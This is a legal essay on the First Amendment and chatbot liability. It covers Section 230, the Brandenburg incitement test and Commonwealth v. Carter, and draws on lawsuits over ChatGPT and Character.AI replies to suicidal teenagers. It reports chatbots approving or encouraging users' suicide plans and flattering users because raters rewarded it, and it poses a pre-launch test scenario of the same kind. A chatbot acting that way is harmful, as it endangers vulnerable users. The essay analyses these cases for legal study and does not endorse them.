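Training is less like editing, because some of it rewards whatever raters liked, and nobody can read the resulting weights as a policy. Kagan did not address feeds that respond only to users' behaviour and give them what they seem to want, without independent content standards. A chatbot that flatters because flattery scored well with raters is close to such a feed. In August 2026 a federal judge in California told Meta, Google and TikTok that algorithms which predict what users will find interesting are not protected speech, according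 to Law360's *Social Media Giants Denied Pause Of Calif. Kids Algorithm Law*. If other judges agree, training a model to please will be hard to defend as editing.

*Moody* also protects decisions to exclude content, whereas the families complain that the companies excluded too little. No one has identified an instruction behind the reply about what Adam Raine owed his parents, and the Raines themselves say OpenAI's policy told the model not to encourage self-harm. The company's claim to be the speaker is therefore strongest for a refusal or a crisis referral, which its staff planned, and weakest for the replies that led to the suits. *In NetChoice Cases, Supreme Court Labels a Surprisingly Narrow Class*, from the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), stresses that the justices wanted courts to settle such questions case by case. EPIC had urged the Court to be that cautious, so it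 has an interest in reading the opinion narrowly, but Kagan's exclusion of purely responsive feeds supports its reading.

If a court accepted the company as the speaker, a law aimed at the content of its replies would usually face strict scrutiny. The company would also be responsible for the replies as their author and could not shift the blame to anyone else.

### The user

A chatbot's reply depends on the user's message, and a Character.AI user may also have invented the character that replies. In August 2026, a dispute about online shopping gave some support to the idea that the user is the one acting. The AI company Perplexity makes Comet, a browser whose assistant can shop on Amazon for a customer. Amazon argued that this broke federal and California laws against unauthorised computer access, and a trial judge ordered Perplexity to stop.

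The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, lifted the ban. It reasoned that when a customer gives the assistant a task, it is "the user who 'accessed' Amazon's computers", as quoted in Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026). Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) notes that no federal appeals court had previously applied the federal access law to such tools. FindLaw calls the ruling narrow, and it may not last, since Amazon asked the full court on 18 August to rehear the case. Mike Masnick of Techdirt draws the more modest lesson that a person, not the software, does the accessing, and that the hard part is deciding which person.

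Comet's user asked for a purchase and got one, but Adam Raine did not ask ChatGPT to tell him that he owed his parents nothing, so the reasoning about Comet applies poorly to encouragement. It applies better when a user dictates the content of a farewell note and has the chatbot tidy the prose. The person who writes a persona is somewhere in between, and on Character.AI that person may be a stranger to the user who later talks to the persona. Writing a short description of a moody queen is a creative act, but it differs from writing the queen's answer to a boy in distress.

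Users therefore have a speaker's right in their own messages and in the personas they write, and some claim to replies they closely direct. Who is to blame is a separate question. Lawler, an editor at The Verge, reported in November 2025 that OpenAI argued Adam had misused ChatGPT. The company cited terms of use that forbid minors to use it without a parent's consent and forbid anyone to use it for suicide or self-harm. That argument concerns fault and causation, so OpenAI can make it without showing that Adam authored the replies. If he had authored them, he would have encouraged his own suicide, and his parents would have little basis for a lawsuit.

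### The model

Conway cited *Miles v. City Council of Augusta*, a case about a cat called Blackie, against the idea that the chatbot has any right of its own. Blackie's owners had trained him to make sounds resembling human speech, and they asked the public for contributions. After complaints, the police in Augusta, Georgia, insisted that they buy a business licence. They paid, then sued the city for violating their freedom of speech and association. They lost, as Bomboy (2025) recounts in *Lawsuit analyzes First Amendment protection for AI chatbots in civil case*. The trial judge found that the city wanted revenue from people's occupations and was not targeting speech, and the appeals court agreed. In a footnote, the appeals judges added that the Bill of Rights did not protect Blackie because he "cannot be considered a 'person'". They joked that even if it did, his owners had no need to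 assert his right because he could clearly speak for himself.

Character Technologies dismissed this as "three cursory sentences in a humorous footnote" that did not address listeners' rights. That is a fair description of *Miles*, but the rule doesn't depend on that case. Constitutional rights belong to people, and to organisations such as corporations through which people act. The company also quoted Justice Antonin Scalia's remark in *Citizens United v. Federal Election Commission* (2010) that the First Amendment is written in terms of "speech, not speakers". Scalia was defending people who speak together through a corporation, and he did not have to consider words with no person behind them.

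A legislature can create new legal persons. In July 2026 Delaware officials announced a plan for a legal structure, the AIC, that would give corporate personhood to firms that run autonomously, according to Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026). The legal person would still be the firm, so the plan would not give personhood to ChatGPT or Character.AI, which are products of ordinary companies.

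The model currently has no rights to assert, no money to pay damages, and no mental state that the law recognises. A court can't use the word "want" in a chatbot's reply to satisfy an element of a crime, though researchers may argue about whether a model has something like intentions.

### Nobody

Lawyers for the families mostly prefer this answer. Matthew Bergman, who represents several of those suing Character.AI, told Bloomberg Law that the technology is "unhooked to human intervention". He said a company sets some rough parameters, and then the chatbot is "on its own". In June 2026, the plaintiffs in a suicide case about Google's Gemini similarly argued that its outputs "are not speech at all" and that Google's design choices do not change this, according to MLex's *Google can't hide behind First Amendment in suicide case, US plaintiffs argue* (2026).

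The argument defeats the company's claim to be a speaker, but it doesn't settle the question of listeners' rights, and it may damage the families' own case. If the chatbot was on its own, the company can reply that nobody there intended the words or knew of them. The company could easily quote Bergman's phrase in its defence against any claim that requires intent or knowledge. The argument does much less harm to a claim that the company designed the product badly, since a machine may be dangerous because nobody controls it.

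Someone can still be liable for AI-generated text that has no speaker. In June, a German court held Google liable for false information in its AI-written search summaries, although the court described the text as the result of an algorithm and not the expression of anybody's conviction. Navaroli, who reports the case, points out that Germany has no First Amendment, so the ruling shows only that liability is compatible with the absence of a speaker.

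### Claiming the words while denying responsibility

Garcia's lawyers accused Character Technologies of wanting to "have it both ways" by attributing speech to something that was not a person while claiming a right that only persons have. The company could answer this because it relied chiefly on its users' right to hear the output. The accusation is stronger against a company that claims the output as its own expression.

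A speaker can claim words as its own and still deny liability for them, as novelists do when a reader imitates a character. Eugene Volokh gave Bloomberg Law the example of *Romeo and Juliet*, which romanticizes teenage suicide, and said he did not want a jury deciding whether that was unreasonable. On this view, a company could argue that its AI system's replies were its own speech and that the First Amendment protects them, however badly some listeners react.

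To prove that the speech is its own, as it was for the editors in *Moody*, OpenAI has to show that its people made choices about what ChatGPT writes to users in distress. But the more precisely it shows this, the easier it becomes for a family to prove that those people knew what they were doing. In the suit over the Florida State University shooting, OpenAI says that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. That defense is consistent with a general right to publish, just as the publisher of a chemistry textbook need not know its readers. It is harder to reconcile with a claim that OpenAI exercised editorial judgment over the replies the gunman received.

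US courts let a defendant plead inconsistent defences, so OpenAI does not have to choose between them at the start of a case, though it may have to in front of a jury.

### Section 230 and other people's words

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 federal statute, makes the choice harder. It stops courts from treating a website as the publisher or speaker of information that someone else provided, so a review site is not liable for a customer's defamatory review. In coordinated California suits over social media and young people, the *Court's Ruling re Defendants' Motion to Strike* (2024) describes it as immunity from liability for "speaking or publishing third-party content". The same court had let a negligence claim proceed because parts of it rested on failings other than publishing such content.

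Section 230 immunity covers a chatbot company only if the words came from somebody else, while the company has a speaker's right only if the words are its own. *Moody* seemed to let a company claim both, because a social media feed consists of other people's posts and can still be the platform's expression. *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024) concerned a ten-year-old who died after TikTok's algorithm showed her videos of a dangerous challenge. Another federal appeals court reasoned there that if the recommendations were TikTok's own expression, Section 230 did not cover them. But in *M.P. v. Meta* (2025), a different appeals court applied the immunity to Facebook's algorithm.

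A chatbot company has a weaker claim than either platform. Under the statute, anyone responsible even "in part" for creating or developing information counts as its provider. The best argument for immunity is that a model recombines other people's text in response to a user's prompt. In *O'Kroley v. Fastcase* (2016), an appeals court applied Section 230 to automated extracts in Google's search results, even though they ran together in a way that linked a man to a crime against a child. But Google had copied those words from a web page, while the reply to Adam about his parents was new text that ChatGPT generated.

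Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, told the Daily Journal that Section 230 does not apply because OpenAI is itself the publisher of ChatGPT's output. In *Can AI Libel You?*, Volokh and Bambauer also conclude that the statute does not protect AI-generated content, even though Volokh is sympathetic to the companies on the First Amendment. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told a Senate hearing in 2023 that he did not think Section 230 was "even the right framework", according to Semafor.

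OpenAI nevertheless argued in its November 2025 answer in *Raine* that Section 230 blocks the family's claims, Lawler reported. No ruling on that defence had emerged by early December 2026. Semafor reports that Character.AI had earlier sought dismissal on the same ground and that Conway did not address it. Bloomberg Law, however, wrote in October 2025 that nobody had yet invoked the statute in the chatbot cases, so OpenAI's answer is the only clear example. That answer may mean little, since defendants often list every available defence to avoid losing one. When Google sought dismissal of a libel suit over its chatbot, it made three arguments, none of them based on Section 230.

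### How a company comes to know something

That libel suit is also the best available guide to how courts assess a company's state of mind. Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist, alleges that Google's chatbots falsely accused him of sexual assault, among other things. The two sides agreed to treat him as a public figure for now, so he must meet the *Sullivan* standard of knowing or reckless falsehood. The relevant knowledge is the company's, not the AI's (The Volokh Conspiracy, 2025). But a company knows things only through people. In July 2026, Judge Adams (2026) applied a rule in *Robert Starbuck v. Google LLC* that the state of mind must be "brought home" to the individuals responsible for the publication.

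Starbuck's lawyers wrote to Google on 31 July and 12 August 2025, before the earliest of the 22 statements he is suing over, which dates from 14 August. Google objected that the complaint did not quote the letters and that they had gone to its legal department, not to engineers. Adams let the case proceed, reasoning that the letters might have listed the same statements and reached people who could have corrected the chatbot but chose not to. She was not convinced that the legal department had no responsibility for policing the output, since managing such a tool is "certainly a team effort".

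At this stage, Delaware courts ask only whether the plaintiff's account is possible, so the decision doesn't establish what Google knew, but it does show why notice matters. In *Walters*, the Georgia libel case, OpenAI won partly because there was no evidence that anyone at the company could have known that the particular output would probably be false. Starbuck, by contrast, alleges that Google was warned and did nothing.

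The strictest mental-state requirement for a death by suicide would be that somebody at the company had a user's death as a goal. None of the evidence described so far from the families' suits suggests that anyone did, and a company that wants subscribers has no obvious reason to have that goal. When the Raines amended their complaint in October 2025, their lawyers moved from a theory of reckless indifference to one of intentional misconduct. A company that deliberately relaxes a rule on self-harm does act intentionally, but what it intends is the change to the rule. That would not be enough for incitement, which requires an intent to produce the unlawful act itself.

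In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that about 0.15% of its weekly users, more than a million people, have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. So OpenAI knew that many users were at risk, but this doesn't establish that it knew ChatGPT was encouraging some of them, or Adam Raine in particular. His parents allege that OpenAI's software flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm. Under the rule in Adams, a score in a database does not by itself count as anyone's knowledge. But a company can't make itself safe by arranging for nobody to look, because courts may treat deliberate avoidance of a likely fact as knowledge of it.

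A company is reckless if it is aware of a serious and unjustified risk and decides to go ahead anyway. It can be negligent without being aware of the risk, if a reasonably careful company would have found and dealt with it.

### Knowing help and passive failure

*Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023) makes it harder to hold a company liable merely for knowing that its product is being misused. After an Islamic State gunman killed Nawras Alassaf in an Istanbul nightclub, his relatives sued Twitter, Facebook and Google under a federal law on aiding terrorism. They alleged that the companies had known for years that the group used their sites to recruit and raise money, and had done too little to remove it. The Supreme Court unanimously rejected the claim. It held that aiding a wrong requires conscious and culpable participation, and that the companies had treated the group like any other user. Their failure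 to remove the group was passive, and the relatives had identified no separate duty to act. The Court reasoned similarly in *Smith & Wesson v. Estados Unidos Mexicanos* (2025), where Mexico alleged that American gun makers knew some dealers were supplying traffickers.

A chatbot company could also argue that it offers everyone the same service and gives no special help to anyone who wants to die. That argument is serious when the company is accused of failing to end a conversation or alert a parent, and the family would need another basis for a duty to act. The argument is weaker when a reply encourages the user or offers practical help, because the company's own system composes the reply, whereas other people wrote the posts in *Taamneh*. Adam also described his plans to ChatGPT, while Twitter had no message from the gunman announcing the attack.

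*Taamneh* also interprets a federal statute, so state judges are free to read their own law differently. The case concerns helping someone else commit a wrong, but suicide is not a crime in almost any state, so most of the families sue the companies for the companies' own faults. Garcia's claim against Google fits *Taamneh* better, because she alleged that Google helped Character Technologies wrong her son. Conway let the claim proceed. Tech Justice Law Project, which represented Garcia, attributes this to her allegations that Google gave significant assistance and actually knew of the harms.

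### A report that arrives before launch

Suppose a company's testers run 400 simulated conversations with a new companion chatbot. In 60 of them, the simulated user describes a plan to die and the chatbot says the plan makes sense. The testers send a report to the head of product, who reads it and launches the chatbot unchanged a week later. A real user then dies after a similar reply.

The report would show that the person responsible for the launch knew the chatbot sometimes validates such plans and, unless real users behave very differently from simulated ones, that some users would receive such replies. It would not show that anyone wanted this user dead or that she knew he would receive such a reply. Nor would it show that anyone was practically certain to die, because the testers measured replies, not deaths. Under a law that requires knowledge, the outcome could therefore depend on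 exactly what the company has to know.

Recklessness fits best, because she knew of the danger and a launch date is a poor reason for accepting it. *Taamneh* would give her little help, since launching a product is the company's own act. But if the chatbot already on sale had failed in 100 of the same 400 conversations, replacing it would have reduced the risk, and the family would have to argue that the company should have withdrawn both chatbots. A filter that cut the failures to two or three before launch would weaken the case further, although a jury might still find negligence.

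If the report never got past the testers, the family would have trouble proving that the people who approved the launch were aware of the risk. The family could still claim negligence, because a careful company makes sure that such a report reaches those people. The state attorneys general who sued OpenAI in October rely on roughly this kind of evidence. According to Bernard and Hendrix, the suits allege that whistleblowers and internal watchdogs had indicated that OpenAI "should be aware" of the dangers in its products. That phrase describes negligence. To prove recklessness, a plaintiff would need the internal messages that show who was aware of the dangers, and when.

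## Whether encouraging suicide is incitement

Incitement is an exception to First Amendment protection that depends on intent. Proof that a company recklessly launched a dangerous chatbot therefore would not make the chatbot's replies incitement, though it might support a claim for damages. When Character Technologies asked Judge Conway to dismiss Garcia's suit, it argued, according to AEI, that speech outside exceptions such as incitement and obscenity is presumptively protected from claims for damages.

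### The test and its five requirements

The test for incitement comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969). A Ku Klux Klan leader had invited a television reporter to a rally on an Ohio farm, where some of the participants were armed. In a filmed speech, he announced a march on Congress and warned that there "might have to be some revengeance taken" if the government kept suppressing white people. An Ohio court convicted him under a 1919 law against advocating violence as a means of political reform and sentenced him to one to ten years in prison.

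The justices reversed the conviction, holding that a state may punish someone for advocating force or lawbreaking only if the advocacy is "directed to inciting or producing imminent lawless action" and is also "likely to incite or produce such action". The Ohio law did not distinguish between teaching that violence is morally right, which is protected, and preparing a group for violence and "steeling it" to act.

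That rule has five requirements. The speaker must advocate an act and must intend his words to bring it about, because courts read "directed" to require intent. The act must be unlawful and imminent, and the words must be likely to produce it. If any requirement is not met, the exception does not apply.

The U.S. Supreme Court took the imminence requirement seriously in *Hess v. Indiana* (1973). A sheriff was clearing antiwar demonstrators from a street at Indiana University when Gregory Hess said loudly that they would take the street "later", or perhaps "again", and the sheriff arrested him. The Court threw out the conviction because Hess had at worst advocated illegal action "at some indefinite future time". It added that he had addressed nobody in particular, so he was not advocating any action "in the normal sense". Justice William Rehnquist dissented. He thought a loud remark to a crowd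 could easily be a call for more or less immediate action, and that the majority had preferred its own reading of an ambiguous sentence.

*Counterman v. Colorado* (2023) dealt with the state of mind a speaker must have to be punished for threats. Over several years, Billy Counterman sent the singer Coles Whalen many Facebook messages, including one that told her to die. His lawyers argued that he was mentally ill and did not understand that the messages were threatening. The justices could require proof that a speaker meant to frighten his target, knew she would be frightened, or was reckless about it, as Clay Calvert (2023) explains in an article also titled *Counterman v. Colorado*. Five justices chose recklessness as the minimum.

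The majority kept a stricter rule for incitement than for threats because incitement is commonly "a hair's-breadth away" from political advocacy (quoted in The New Republic's *Don't Panic About the Supreme Court's Right to Protest Ruling—Yet*). Protesters who curse the government need more room for error than someone who sends threatening messages to a stranger.

The intent requirement also applies when a private person sues. Justice Sonia Sotomayor (2024) made this point in *Mckesson v. Doe*, when the Court declined to hear the case. A Baton Rouge police officer had sued a protest's leader for negligence after someone at the protest hit him in the face with a hard object. Sotomayor wrote that, under *Counterman*, incitement requires intent "whether civil or criminal", and a standard like negligence is not enough for punishing speech. So if a family's claim can succeed only by showing incitement,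 the family must prove the same intent a prosecutor would have to prove.

### What the words themselves can satisfy

A chatbot that urges a user to die meets the requirement of advocacy more easily than Hess did, because it addresses one person and responds to what he has just written. But the chatbot's words are often ambiguous. Volokh and Bambauer (2025), discussing Garcia's case on a podcast, noted that the chatbot had earlier told Sewell Setzer not to harm himself. On the last day, he said he wanted to join the character, and the chatbot welcomed the idea. A jury would have had to decide whether that reply advocated suicide or was a line in a romance, much as Rehnquist thought the trial court was entitled to decide what Hess meant. ChatGPT's reply about what Adam Raine owed his parents is less ambiguous because the conversation was plainly about his death, though approving a decision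 is not quite the same as urging it.

A last conversation may meet the imminence requirement even if the messages in the months before it do not. Garcia alleged that her son died "just seconds" after receiving a message to come as soon as possible, whereas the speaker in Hess said "later." The reply to Adam about his parents came five days before he died. That is not an indefinite future, but few judges would call it imminent, and the replies he received the previous autumn came much earlier.

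This is a serious problem for the families, because much of what they complain of happened slowly. They describe growing dependence on the chatbot, isolation from relatives and increasing familiarity with the idea of dying. The Court's phrase about steeling a group to act fits this process fairly well, but *Brandenburg* still requires imminent action. A court could use the earlier messages as evidence of what the last ones meant, but it could not treat an exchange in November as incitement to a death in April.

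Imminence depends on how soon the AI system urges the user to act, not on when he acts. Advice to wait until next month does not become incitement if he acts that evening, and urging him to act now still meets the imminence requirement if he hesitates.

*An AI Chatbot and a Teen's Death* (Calvert, 2024) suggested that Character Technologies could dispute likelihood because thousands of minors apparently used the app and only one had killed himself. That comparison seems too broad. Under *Brandenburg*, this advocacy must have been likely to produce the act, and most of those thousands had presumably never told a character that they wanted to die and been invited to come. The right comparison is with users in Sewell's position who received a similar message. Nobody has published that rate, and it could still be low, since most people who have suicidal thoughts do not act on them. A family would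 do better to rely on signs in the conversation itself, such as a stated plan or a user writing that he is ready but afraid.

### What is missing

The law recognises no mental state in a model, so a person would have to have the intent. Henderson, Hashimoto and Lemley (2023), in *Where's the Liability in Harmful AI Speech?*, think proving a developer's necessary mental state is "nearly impossible" at the scale of modern systems. Calvert thought it highly unlikely that Garcia could prove the required intent, and Volokh saw in her case no purpose to promote suicide.

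Henderson and colleagues describe one way a company might come closer to the required state of mind. It might tell the employees who rate a model's replies to make sure the model is always responsive and helpful, with no exception for requests that involve crime. If the raters follow this instruction, the model gets better at answering harmful requests. The paper treats this as a possible basis for liability for aiding a crime, where knowledge can matter. It would probably fall short of incitement, because the company and its raters wanted an obliging model.

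An outsider who trains a model for a harmful purpose is in a different position. Henderson and colleagues mention a researcher who trained one on hateful posts from the message board 4chan and set it to post there automatically. If someone similarly trained a chatbot to talk its users into suicide, the intent would be his, and nothing in *Brandenburg* suggests that he could escape liability because software chose the words.

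A speaker who urges suicide could still answer that suicide is generally not a crime, so the action he urged was not lawless. The Minnesota Supreme Court rejected the incitement exception for this reason in *State v. Melchert-Dinkel* (2014), a prosecution over online encouragement of suicide. By 1975 only two states still listed suicide as a crime, and both have since stopped. Virginia was a possible exception as late as 2018, because the English common-law crime of suicide might technically have survived there, according to Simple Justice's *Carter and the Squishy First Amendment* (2018). Calvert's plain-language definition of incitement also excludes suicide, since he describes a speaker who gets a listener to commit violence or an unlawful act "against someone else".

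A prosecutor would be arguing in a circle if he relied on an aiding-suicide statute to show lawless action. The user's act is lawful, and the only crime would be the encouragement itself. The incitement exception is meant to determine whether the state may punish that encouragement, and it would place no limit on the state if the state could satisfy it by forbidding the words.

A better argument might be that "lawless" includes "violent", because the Court in *Brandenburg* referred to advocating force as well as lawbreaking. But the Court mentioned force when describing the advocacy, and then required that the result be lawless action. Neither *Brandenburg* nor *Hess* involved a listener who might harm only himself, so the Court had no reason to consider whether "lawless" covers suicide.

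### The six kinds of output under the test

Even if a court treated suicide as lawless action, and a person who wanted the user to die had written every reply, most of the output the families complain of would still fail the remaining requirements for incitement.

| Kind of output | Is it advocacy? | Is the act imminent and likely? | Could it be incitement? |
|---|---|---|---|
| General discussion of suicide | No | Irrelevant without advocacy | No |
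| Approval of it in the abstract | Only of an idea | Rarely | No |
| Encouragement of one person | Yes | Only if he is close to acting | Occasionally |
| Pressure at the moment of the act | Yes | Usually | Yes |
| Practical help | Not by itself | Depends on when he means to use it | Only if it comes with urging |
| Failure to interrupt or refer | No | Irrelevant without advocacy | No |

Practical help is harder to classify than the table suggests. In *Rice v. Paladin Enterprises* (1997), a federal appeals court considered a manual for contract killers that a reader had used to murder three people. Henderson and colleagues explain that the court found the instructions too detailed to be protected as abstract advocacy. The publisher could be liable if the plaintiffs showed that it had published the book specifically to assist such crimes. Unusually, the publisher had conceded key facts about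 its intent. Detailed help can therefore lose the protection that a general defence of suicide would keep. But the claim in *Rice* was for aiding murder, so the decision gives little support for treating help with a lawful act as incitement.

Without the two assumptions, none of the six qualifies as incitement when an ordinary company runs the chatbot. Pressure at the moment of the act comes closest, but it doesn't qualify because nobody at the company meant the user to die and because killing himself would not be a crime.

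### Whether *Brandenburg* is the right test

In *The First Amendment and Speech Urging Suicide*, Calvert (2019) argues that speech urging suicide should stay protected unless it meets the *Brandenburg* test for incitement, even when the charge is involuntary manslaughter, which does not require an intent to kill. He was responding to the case of Michelle Carter, who was convicted of manslaughter for urging her boyfriend to kill himself. The highest court in Massachusetts had just upheld her conviction, relying on the exception for speech integral to criminal conduct, which Calvert considers too "elastic".

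This position is appealing because it protects people who say the wrong thing. A friend who tells a depressed man that she understands why he wants to die, or that she feels the same, may be tactless or in trouble herself. If recklessness were enough for liability, she would have to guess whether a jury might later find her reckless. Under Calvert's rule, she is protected unless she intended him to kill himself. Calvert can also cite precedent. In *McCollum v. CBS* and *Herceg v. Hustler Magazine*, families blamed deaths on a song and a magazine article, and the courts required them to meet the incitement test.

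But Calvert concedes that *Brandenburg* might not have protected Carter, which is hard to reconcile with the test's requirement of lawless action. If suicide is not lawless, the test would automatically protect her and anyone else who talks another person into it. His proposal makes sense only if a court treats suicide as lawless or drops that requirement. A test of intent, imminence and likelihood alone might be a good rule for speech between two people, but a court that adopted it would be creating a new rule rather than applying *Brandenburg*. Calvert also acknowledges, in *First Amendment Envelope Pushers*, that intent is hard to prove from circumstantial evidence, which is often the only kind available.

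His opponents think that a test for political agitation does not suit private pressure on a vulnerable person. *Counterman* supports them to some extent, because the Court justified the intent requirement on the ground that incitement is close to political protest. Older cases help them too. Justice William O. Douglas's concurrence in *Brandenburg* quoted a 1919 dissent in which Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes defended the expression of opinion "where private rights are not concerned". The court in *Herceg* applied the test but traced incitement law to worries about crowds. A speaker at a rally faces hecklers, reporters and rival speakers, whereas a boy reading a chatbot's replies alone at night hears from nobody else, and the replies contribute very little to public debate.

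Volokh and Bambauer give weight to the distinction between speech to the public and one-to-one conversation. A rule that made singers or novelists liable for the reactions of a few listeners or readers would deprive everyone else of the work. Volokh accepts that a person in a one-to-one conversation might be liable for ignoring what they knew about the other, because such a rule would not affect books and songs. He doubts the rule should extend to chatbots. Their replies are customised but still come from a program that serves a large public, and in his view the technology cannot distinguish a suicidal user from one who is playing a part. He also dislikes the idea of a chatbot refusing to talk normally to anyone it classifies as fragile, though he allows that children may need different rules.

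Bambauer is less sure, because a record company knows nothing about the person listening to a song, while an online company often has a long history of what each user has written. The Raines' later allegation that OpenAI's software flagged hundreds of Adam's messages supports her point. Flags can be wrong, so the allegation does not fully answer Volokh, but it weakens the comparison between a chatbot company and a publisher that doesn't know its readers.

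She adds that courts sometimes award damages for careless speech without explaining how the awards fit the First Amendment. Her example is someone who tells another person that it is safe to go because no car is coming. Nobody would expect the injured person to prove incitement. These awards are good evidence that *Brandenburg* does not govern every case in which words lead to physical harm, although courts will have to reconcile them with *Counterman*'s treatment of negligence.

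On the whole, the opponents seem right that the test fits badly. It is mainly meant to prevent the suppression of political dissent, and one of its requirements excludes suicide for a reason unrelated to the value of the speech. Calvert's concern still holds, because any replacement must also allow honest and clumsy conversations about wanting to die.

### Why failing the test does not mean immunity

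On AEI's account, Character Technologies argued that every claim in Garcia's suit had to be dismissed because the suit targeted expressive content that fell into no unprotected category. This is close to the position that the First Amendment puts a chatbot's encouragement of suicide beyond the reach of the law, which can seem to follow if the company never intends a death and suicide is not lawless.

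The conclusion does not follow, because incitement is only one of the exceptions to First Amendment protection. Counterman's messages to Whalen did not urge her to break the law, yet a state may punish threats if it proves recklessness. Mary Anne Franks told Bloomberg Law that calling a chatbot's output speech "doesn't mean it's not also incitement or threats or sexual exploitation". She also noted that some states make it a crime to tell someone to commit suicide. Whether such a law falls within the exception for speech integral to criminal conduct is disputed, and *Brandenburg* does not resolve that question.

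Even if no exception applies, a law can survive if it passes strict scrutiny. A ban on every favourable remark about suicide would almost certainly fail, since it would cover novels, philosophy and arguments for assisted dying. A law that banned only pressing a particular person to kill himself, after he has said he is about to, would have a much better chance. It would serve the same interest in preserving life while leaving nearly all discussion of suicide unrestricted.

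If a legislature copied the intent requirement from *Brandenburg* into a law against encouraging suicide, the law could punish someone who built a chatbot to drive people to suicide. But an ordinary company could ignore repeated warnings about its chatbot without breaking that law.

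## When words are punished as conduct

To convict Michelle Carter of manslaughter, prosecutors had to prove that she behaved recklessly and that her behaviour caused her boyfriend's death. They did not have to meet the incitement test. The highest court in Massachusetts held that the First Amendment did not protect what she told him, because her words were part of the crime. If that reasoning extends to a chatbot's replies, a company could be liable even if nobody there wanted a user to die. The reasoning depends on treating words as conduct, which lawyers do in two quite different ways.

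### Two meanings of "conduct"

Sometimes "conduct" means an act that expresses something, like the student's upside-down flag in *Spence*. In *United States v. O'Brien* (1968), a man burned his draft card to protest the Vietnam War. The Supreme Court upheld his conviction under a test that is fairly easy for the government to meet, because the government's reason for keeping the cards intact had nothing to do with his message. The First Amendment protects expressive conduct, but less strongly than it protects speech.

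Lawyers also use "conduct" for words that carry out a wrong. An official who offers a contract in return for cash is making a corrupt deal, and a robber who tells a cashier to open the till is threatening her. In these cases, calling the words conduct removes their protection. Kent Greenawalt, a legal scholar, explained that agreements, orders and threats differ from other speech because they change the listener's situation instead of telling him something about the world. The robber's threat, for example, leaves the cashier with worse choices than she had before.

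Expressive conduct and words that carry out a wrong get confused when a state wants to restrict a conversation. The state argues that it is regulating conduct and affects speech only incidentally, so that courts will apply the lenient test they use for burning draft cards. But a chatbot's reply consists entirely of words, so anyone who wants to call its encouragement conduct has to show that the words carry out a wrong, as an offer of a bribe does.

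### From a picket line to a therapist's office

The exception for speech integral to criminal conduct comes from a dispute between a drivers' union and an ice company in Kansas City. The union wanted independent ice peddlers to join, so it persuaded every wholesaler except the Empire Storage and Ice Company to stop selling to those who refused. It then picketed Empire peacefully, with truthful placards. Union truck drivers would not cross the picket line, and Empire lost 85% of its business. Under Missouri law, agreeing to the union's demand would have been a crime punishable by up to five years in prison.

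In *Giboney v. Empire Storage & Ice Co* (1949), the Supreme Court upheld an order against picketers whose sole immediate purpose was to make Empire join a scheme that was a crime with or without the picketing. Justice Hugo Black wrote that freedom of speech had rarely been thought to extend to words "used as an integral part of conduct in violation of a valid criminal statute".

The question is harder when a law has nothing to do with speech on its face but someone breaks it by speaking. Congress made it a crime to give "material support or resources" to foreign terrorist organisations, on the ground that these groups are "so tainted by their criminal conduct" that any contribution helps them. The Humanitarian Law Project wanted to teach a Kurdish militant group to settle disputes peacefully through international law. The government argued that the statute regulated conduct.

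Chief Justice John Roberts rejected that reply in *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010). Communicating a message would have broken the law, so the government had to meet a more demanding test than the one in *O'Brien*. The government met that test, and the Court upheld the statute by six votes to three, according to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project*. The Court relied heavily on the judgment of Congress and the executive about national security. The statute also left everyone free to speak independently in the group's favour. A general law can therefore apply to speech, but the government still has to justify applying it that way.

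The Court returned to the subject on 31 March 2026 in *Chiles v. Salazar*. Colorado had banned licensed counsellors from trying to change a young client's sexual orientation or gender identity. Kaley Chiles, a counsellor, only talked to her clients. *The First Amendment in Therapy*, a Syracuse law review article, points out that she prescribed no medication and used no physical treatment. Even so, two lower courts had classed her sessions as professional conduct.

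The U.S. Supreme Court disagreed by eight votes to one, holding that speech does not become conduct "just because a government says so" or because someone can describe it as a treatment. The ban discriminated by viewpoint because it let Chiles support a client who was exploring an identity but not one who wanted to change it. Howe (2026) reported in *Supreme Court sides with therapist in challenge to Colorado’s ban* that the justices sent the case back for the lower courts to apply a stricter standard. The majority did not formally strike down the law, but according to Bloomberg Government's *Supreme Court Rules Against LGBTQ ‘Conversion Therapy’ Ban*, it made clear that Colorado could not enforce the ban against Chiles and counsellors like her.

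NetChoice, the trade association that litigated *Moody*, concluded that the "labeling game" is over. It regularly sues states over internet laws, so it has an interest in a broad reading, but it seems right about labels. A state can't turn months of conversation about loneliness into conduct by calling it a companion service.

*Chiles* does not make bribery or threats lawful, though, and it does not overrule *Giboney*. Colorado could discipline a counsellor without proving harm to any client, whereas a manslaughter conviction requires proof that the defendant caused a death. The reasoning about viewpoint in *Chiles* may matter more for chatbots. A law against encouraging suicide restricts only one viewpoint, much as Colorado's ban did, because people remain free to discourage suicide. Manslaughter law is viewpoint-neutral because it covers deaths caused by bad driving and unsafe buildings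 as well as words.

### *Commonwealth v. Carter*

Carter met Conrad Roy in 2012, when both were visiting relatives in Florida. They lived in different Massachusetts towns and rarely saw each other, so they communicated mostly by text and phone. Roy was depressed and had attempted suicide several times, always stopping or getting help. At first Carter urged him to get treatment. In June 2014 she asked him to come with her to a hospital where she was about to be treated for an eating disorder. He refused, and after that her messages changed.

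He was 18 and she was 17. By July she was helping him plan how, where and when he would die. When he worried about his parents and sisters, she replied that they would accept it and that she would take care of them. She scolded him for putting it off and made him promise to do it. At one point she threatened to get him help if he did not go ahead.

On the evening of 12 July, Roy drove to a shop's car park and began the attempt in his truck. He and Carter, who was miles away, spoke twice by phone, for more than forty minutes each time. Nobody recorded the calls, so the main evidence of what happened is a text that Carter sent to a friend two months later. She wrote that he had become scared and got out of the truck, and that she had told him "to get back in". Roy got back in and died, and Carter did not call anyone.

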